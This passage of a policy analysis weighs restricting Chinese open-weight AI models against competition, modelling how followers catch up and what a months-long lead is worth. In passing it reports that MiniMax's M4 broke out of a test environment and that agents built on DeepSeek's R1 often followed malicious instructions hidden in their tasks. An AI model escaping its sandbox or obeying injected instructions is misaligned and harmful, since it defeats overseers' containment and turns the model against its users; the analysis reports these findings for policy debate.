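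Analysts differ on what the draft means. In his October CNAS analysis, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri sees a potential shift away from China's long support for open models and considers what it would mean for countries that want AI they control. A columnist in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply but is not doing so. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, had predicted on October 1 that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain free to download. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, argued in July that open source was too useful for the Communist Party to drop.

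The draft did not immediately stop releases. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights three weeks after the draft came out, but it first removed some hacking training, and other developers have also become more cautious. Ma (2026) reported on December 8 in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax and DeepSeek were delaying the weights of their most advanced models. MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its new model, M4, and offered them separately to a few approved Chinese research institutions. MiniMax said M4 had found serious flaws in widely used software and broken out of a test environment. DeepSeek had published a safety policy the week before that set stricter conditions for releasing its best models.

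Ma writes for the state-run Global Times, which has reason to present the companies as responsible. Still, the changes fit the pattern that Cheung and Wang identified in August: free release for basic models, security reviews for frontier models, and only domestic use for the most sensitive ones. ChinaTalk attributed earlier closures to the need for revenue, which may also be contributing to these changes.

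If Chinese releases stopped, companies could keep the models they had already downloaded, but those models would become outdated. If no better open model followed, K3.1 Pro's lag would grow from 64 days at release to 429 days a year later. Ergo or another American model would probably replace it before then, so the loss to American companies depends on how quickly American developers can catch up.

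A Chinese halt to open model releases would also do less for American security than it might seem to. Foreign companies and hackers would no longer get new Chinese models for free, but the Chinese military could still use them. Beijing would make the decision and could reverse it.

### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction argue that free Chinese models create a dependence that China can exploit later. Sharma argues that China gives the weights away and sells the surrounding services, much as Huawei built its position in telephone networks. *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (Axios, 2026) quotes a speaker at a CNAS event who warned of a "Huawei model on steroids" in poorer countries. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) presents the problem as free riding.

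The comparison with Huawei fits Chinese AI services better than it fits downloadable Chinese models. A telephone network needs its supplier for repairs and spare parts, while a company that has downloaded a model can run it itself or switch to another host. The company may still depend on the developer for the next version, and on tools that work best with Chinese models.

Supporters also worry about security, and test results support that concern. In 2025 CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's R1 were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. This shows that R1's safeguards are weak, not that DeepSeek planted a vulnerability on purpose. A narrow rule for sensitive uses, such as code for power stations, would address the danger more directly than a rule based only on a model's origin.

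Amodei shares some of these concerns but rejects a ban. In *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that his main fear was an authoritarian government building models more powerful than America's and using them for military superiority or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the models have open weights. He instead supports chip controls, action against distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed (The Next Web, 2026). Those tests could still delay or prevent some American open releases.

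### The case for competition

The July open letter led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the main statement of the case for competition. In the copy released by Microsoft (2026), the signers argue that American leadership depends less on "one frontier AI model" than on an open ecosystem that reaches every part of the economy. They point to open-source software, which gave generations of American engineers a shared foundation. They also distinguish distillation from theft and ask for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against misuse, as CEPA reports.

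Google and OpenAI also signed the letter, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The letter therefore had support from two closed developers, not only from companies that sell chips and servers. But signing was easy for them because it did not require them to publish anything.

Others make a foreign policy argument for keeping American open models available. Just Security argues that shutting them down would not slow China and would send the rest of the world to Chinese models, since most governments and universities cannot build their own. After the June order against Anthropic's models, Saif Khan said at the CNAS event that he expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open models "at least on the margin".

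Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer open models a national priority. Users can often remove a model's safeguards easily, so developers would have to make models safer partly by not teaching them dangerous skills, as Moonshot tried to do with K3.1 Pro. This complicates the competition strategy, because a model without those skills may also be less useful for legitimate security work, and customers could choose a less careful developer's model instead.

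### The case for leaving the market alone

David Sacks sees the proposed restrictions mainly as an attempt by the two richest closed developers to use the government against cheaper competitors. He wrote in July that these companies were "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue". ChinaTechNews, citing Axios' sources, reports that every few months large AI companies or their allies had brought the administration proposals to restrict open models. Sacks has also suggested that companies' own defenses against distillation reduce the need for government action.

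In this view, American companies can judge whether a Chinese model is good enough and safe enough for their purposes. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes businesses weighing lower costs against security risks. Chinese analysts quoted by Zhang agree that adoption is a natural market choice and that limits would be hard to enforce, though they have an obvious interest in the answer.

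The argument is convincing for a company that uses a model to sort its own email, because the company bears most of the losses from the model's mistakes. It is weaker for a software supplier whose Chinese model writes insecure code, because many of the losses would fall on customers who never chose the model. Requiring suppliers to disclose which models they use would help those customers decide whether to use the software, and it would cost far less than a ban.

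## Whether a lead lasts, and what a few months are worth

Supporters and critics of restriction both make assumptions about whether the American lead will last and what it is worth. Benchmarks can't measure either, because they show only how far behind open models have been. Predicting whether the lead will last requires a theory of how followers catch up, and judging its worth, which is step 6 of the argument, requires a view of what someone could do with the time.

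### How better methods help leaders and followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from a simple relation between money and performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts it into operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance p. Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, so both functions rise over time. Reaching a given performance therefore costs less each year, which is called the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same budget also buys a better model each year, which is called the performance effect. Followers can therefore reach old capabilities while the leader uses the same improvements to reach new ones.

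The paper gives no catch-up times, but they are easy to calculate for a hypothetical case. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and better algorithms triple what each operation achieves every year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years. If the follower's compute also triples every year, its effective compute grows ninefold a year and the wait falls to ln 10 / ln 9 ≈ 1.05 years.

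The leader has also improved by then. If both developers' compute triples every year, the follower stays 1.05 years behind indefinitely. If only the leader's compute grows, the lag increases by six months every year. Better algorithms alone therefore spread capabilities but don't end the lead.

Real open models are much closer than this. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months in early 2026, or six under a stricter rule. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched GPT-5 less than six months later, with perhaps an eleventh of the compute. At ninefold annual growth, six months makes up for only a threefold compute deficit, so something else must account for the remaining factor of almost four.

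Distillation could cover all of it, if Ho is right that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold. Pilz and colleagues leave distillation out of their basic model because they assume that developers have only the capabilities of models they train themselves. They drop that assumption later, when they discuss access through APIs and published weights.

Open developers also learn from one another. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*, a post in the aiproem newsletter, cites people in the field who say that DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and other Chinese companies close the rest of the gap with post-training. This explanation fits the smaller companies better than it fits Moonshot, which pre-trains its own models.

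Some evidence suggests that seeing a rival's work speeds everyone up. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) found that competitors set about 2.3 times as many new records in periods when they could see the leading solutions as in periods when they could not. If the same holds in AI, publication speeds up all open developers. But closed companies can also study the open models without letting outsiders study theirs.

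Another possibility is that efficiency improves much faster than threefold a year for a developer that is only matching an existing score. MIRI estimates 16- to 60-fold. At those rates, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be five to seven months behind if compute also triples each year. That agrees well with the measured lag but doesn't explain much, because MIRI's estimates already include gains from distillation and tuning for benchmarks.

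Tuning also makes the lag look shorter than it is. But even on private benchmarks, open models trailed by eight to ten months, less than the 12.6 months in the example. A leader's advantage in a single training run may also be smaller than its advantage in total compute, because it needs much of its hardware for experiments and customers.

The model favors followers by assuming that everyone gets the same improvements in efficiency, but Pilz and colleagues point out that leading companies had become reluctant to publish theirs. Some efficiency methods also need scale to work well. In tests on small language models, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that methods that work at any size together reduced the compute needed by up to a factor of 3.5, while methods that depend on scale made the smallest models worse.

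### The argument that everyone converges

A lead can also shrink because there is little left to gain. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so no amount of spending can produce a large advantage over them now. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that something similar will happen to language models as a whole.

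They compare two developers that each begin with a training budget of $1,000. One keeps spending $1,000 on each model, and the other increases its spending about 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. A published scaling law gives each model's pretraining loss:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

C is effective training compute. The 1.7 is loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The table shows the formula's results without the 1.7.

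| Years from the start | Leader's budget | Follower's avoidable loss | Leader's avoidable loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The advantage peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader's budget keeps growing. By the tenth year, the leader spends 340,000 times as much for less than half the peak advantage. With an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, the peak comes after about ten years.

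Moonshot and its rivals are better placed than the follower in this example because their budgets grow. If a follower always has a tenth of the leader's effective compute, its avoidable loss is always 10^0.155 ≈ 1.43 times the leader's. Both losses keep falling, so the difference between them shrinks from the start.

People who use models without training them catch up even sooner, because the cost of running a model of given quality falls faster than the cost of training one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on a benchmark called MMLU-Pro and found that models costing between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens closed in on the best models regardless of price. But when they grouped models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the results were inconclusive, and small models may have fallen further behind.

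They also doubt that the argument covers newer training methods. The formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning lets a model practice on new problems and learn skills that are rare or absent in that text, so there may be no comparable limit. The argument may also fail in contests, where a slightly stronger player can win most games.

### How the choice of measure reverses the result

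A year later, several of the same researchers qualified the conclusion. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether followers converge on leaders depends on the measure of performance. They call a measure "meek" if the difference between two developers shrinks toward zero even when one developer's compute grows exponentially faster than the other's, and "mighty" if some difference remains.

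On any measure with a ceiling, the leader's advantage eventually shrinks toward zero, because both developers get close to the ceiling. On a measure without one, the advantage shrinks toward zero only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, given some mild conditions. That is extremely slow, since going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations raises the double logarithm by about 1 percent. Most measures without a ceiling grow faster, so the leader keeps an advantage on them.

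The gap between two models can shrink on one measure while growing on another. Under the scaling law above, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much compute. The table compares a leader and a follower as both improve, with the leader using that much more compute throughout. It assumes that each step of a task succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Error rate per step (leader, follower) | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task completed half the time |
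|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2% | 90.4%, 81.7% | 69 steps, 34 steps |
| 0.1%, 0.2% | 99.0%, 98.0% | 693 steps, 346 steps |
| 0.01%, 0.02% | 99.9%, 99.8% | 6,931 steps, 3,465 steps |

Customers who need ten-step tasks done will soon stop noticing which model does them, but the leader's model will be further ahead every year for customers who want to hand over the longest possible projects.

Fogelson and colleagues made a similar calculation from METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. They compared the leading models with those of a developer that stopped increasing its spending after GPT-4. Under their formula, the gap in success rates on one-hour tasks shrinks from about 33 percentage points at the start of 2027 to about 13 three years later, while the gap in the length of tasks each can complete grows from about 8 hours to about 310. They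 describe these figures as stylized and don't offer them as forecasts.

Chess engines can be measured against humans or against each other. A cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so someone needs the best engine only to beat other engines, which may keep improving for a long time.

If what counts is reaching a fixed level of capability, such as guiding a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure, chip controls can only delay a rival. They could sustain an advantage by restricting compute if each side gains by outperforming the other, as attackers and defenders of computer networks may. In Fogelson and colleagues' framework, performance on a meek measure converges even when methods are kept secret, provided that some progress still reaches everyone.

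These results concern the long run. Even on a meek measure, the gap rises before it falls, and the fall may take many years. The theory is therefore compatible with an American lead that grows throughout this decade, and a government can't use it to predict how long a particular rule will work.

### What happens to the commercial value of a lead

Sales data show more directly how quickly an advantage loses its value. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales of model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. The median leading version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and about 96 percent within a year. Newer versions from rival companies took roughly four fifths of the lost share.

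A typical version still on sale after a year earned about as much as before, because the platform's revenue had grown twelvefold. The loss of share also varied by type of work. A leading version's share of use halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but did not decline in translation. This roughly fits the distinction between measures, since an older model can translate well enough while programmers keep finding harder work for a better one.

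Companies keep their leads longer than their individual products do. When a new release put a developer well ahead of the average of the five leading developers, about two thirds of the lead remained after six months and two fifths after a year. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 47 such releases. Anthropic had the highest revenue on the platform in 106 of 116 weeks, but it stayed there by constantly releasing new versions.

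Zhang and colleagues also used a model of customer choice to estimate what better open models do to closed companies. In the model, a closed company that stops improving loses share to open alternatives at a rate of:

θ × s × g

θ measures how strongly customers respond to capability, s is the open alternatives' share of the market, and g is how fast the frontier advances. With θ = 2.74, s = 0.19 and g = 1.03, the company loses about 41 percent of its share in a year to open alternatives alone.

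Between early 2024 and May 2026, the gap between the frontier and the best open model fell by about half, from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations on the paper's capability scale. In the paper's model, narrowing the gap that much raises the open alternatives' share from 19 to 39 percent and the yearly loss from 41 to about 66 percent. Customers gain the equivalent of 18 to 49 percent of their spending on paid models, depending on how sensitive they are to price.

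These figures describe a thought experiment more than the market. The 19 percent share covers free services, models the researchers could not match to test scores, and little-used models. It excludes paid use of a strong open model such as GLM-5.2, which counts as competition from an ordinary rival. The measured share of the open alternatives was 27 percent before May 2025 and 15 percent after, although the capability gap narrowed over the whole period. OpenRouter's customers also switch more easily than a bank with a long contract. The model does explain how open models can hurt a closed company without overtaking it, because customers only need a better alternative than they had before.

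### The case that a few months matter

Lost revenue affects the companies, but a government may care more about what the leader can do before others catch up, including with models it has not released. GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026 differ by 0.029 in pretraining loss, which equals a little over two months of progress at the pace METR measured for that year. An open model six months behind the public frontier would therefore be about eight months behind OpenAI's unreleased model.

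A lead of a few months matters most if companies use their best models to build the next ones. Suppose AI progress doubles in speed every year, and an open developer stays exactly six months behind. At the start, its lag equals about five months of progress at the original pace. Two years later, the same six-month lag equals about 20 months of such progress, so the open developer's models would be much further behind the leader's in capability.

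In an extreme version of this argument, the leader's AI improves itself so quickly that followers who are a few months behind never catch up. The comparison with open models doesn't show this yet, since Kimi K3.1 Pro kept pace even after pre-training sped up. But the comparison covers only released models, so it can't rule out that closed companies have a larger lead with models they haven't released.

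A lead also gives defenders time, and here the evidence is better. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to better models and partly to better ways of directing them and filtering their reports.

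The fixes came about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concluded that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". It argues that a program contains a limited number of flaws, so a defender who finds them first can remove them for good. But large programs change all the time, and new code introduces new flaws.

The blogger jyn makes a similar case for the American labs' efforts to get software fixed before open models reached the same ability. The blogger argues that a small model called GLM 5.3-flash now lets almost anyone with some savings run attacks day and night. In jyn's view, the lead reduced the number of flaws left to attack, though it did not prevent the danger.

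Z.ai itself accepted part of this reasoning. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen safeguards and gave selected security partners access first. The model had already beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, although it trailed both at writing exploits. Defenders may therefore have months to prepare for open models that match closed ones at writing exploits, but almost no time to prepare for open models that match them at finding known flaws.

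AI is also easier to regulate while only a few companies have the strongest models. Gundlach and colleagues call this period a "governance window", when officials can deal with a handful of developers and those developers can learn how to make their models safe. They add that it also lets a small group accumulate power.

### The case that a few months matter less

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the best-known argument that inventing a technology first is not decisive. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies technologies that affect many industries, such as machine tools, electricity and computers. He argues that the countries that gained most were those that spread these technologies most widely through their economies, and that doing so took decades and depended on training large numbers of ordinary engineers.

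Ding's cases include the late nineteenth century, when Germany led in much of science and in the chemical industry, but the United States became the stronger economy. He attributes this to American success in spreading machine-based manufacturing across many industries. A century later, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, which Ding attributes to wider American use of computers and a larger supply of people trained to work with them.

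If AI follows this pattern, a country gains little from having the best model six months early and more from having hospitals, factories and offices whose staff know how to use a good one. Open models from any country could help with that. An American manufacturer that improves its production with Kimi K3.1 Pro adds to American output, and a ban on such models would slow the adoption that Ding considers decisive.

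Armed forces often adopt new technology more slowly than companies because they have to test equipment, write doctrine, train people and connect new systems to old ones. Britain first used tanks in 1916, but Germany used them most effectively in 1940 by combining them with radios and aircraft, even though the Allies had more tanks. Ding and Allan Dafoe argued in *Engines of Power* (2023) that electricity also took a long time to change warfare, and that AI may too.

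Chinese military bodies have asked suppliers for systems based on DeepSeek, but there is little public evidence of such systems in use. If an army needs five years to put a new system into service, getting the model six months later lengthens the wait by at most a tenth.

### Where the two cases part

People who think months matter can answer that Ding's examples don't apply to some uses of AI. A skilled team with one model and a target can use a new software exploit without anyone having to reorganize an economy. Steam engines and electric motors also did not design their own successors, so their history is no guide to a technology that may speed up its own development.

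They can also point out that customers adopt new models very quickly. Zhang and colleagues studied data from 277 applications and found that a new leading model typically entered an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching OpenRouter. But these applications were already built around AI and needed only to change a setting to switch models. The finding is weak evidence of how soon a hospital that has never used AI will start, which is the kind of spread Ding means.

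Ding's argument also applies to defense. A fix protects only the people who install it, and attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox security patches to Claude Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from eight of them. Given 21 patches for the core of Windows, it built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Epoch AI found that by October, GLM-5.3 could also turn Firefox fixes into exploits.

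Defenders have to install fixes as well as find flaws early. With a six-month lead, a browser that updates itself can reach most of its users in the first few weeks, so an extra month would add little for them. A hospital that replaces its software every three years gets almost no benefit unless it changes how it installs updates. The lead is worth most to organizations that need about six months to install fixes, because a slightly shorter one would leave them exposed.

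The reply to the argument about self-improving AI is that followers can also use good models for research, including closed ones they rent. Research also needs compute for experiments, which a model cannot supply. That need is a reason to expect gradual acceleration, but it does not help followers much, because leaders have more compute and do not release their newest models right away.

Both sides can accept the same measured lag but disagree about whether someone can use a temporary lead to gain an advantage that remains after the followers catch up. Ding's historical cases suggest that this is hard, because the benefits of a technology arrive slowly and go to whoever uses it well. The argument that a few months matter depends on it sometimes being possible.

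Some benefits of a lead outlast the lead itself. A repaired browser flaw, for example, stays fixed after attackers get better models. Sales of a single model version don't last, because customers leave within months. AI research is the most important case, but it has the least evidence. If a six-month lead in AI lets a company make its next lead longer, chip controls that preserve those six months are very valuable. If the next lead is only as long as the last, the controls provide extra time, and their value depends on how well people use it.
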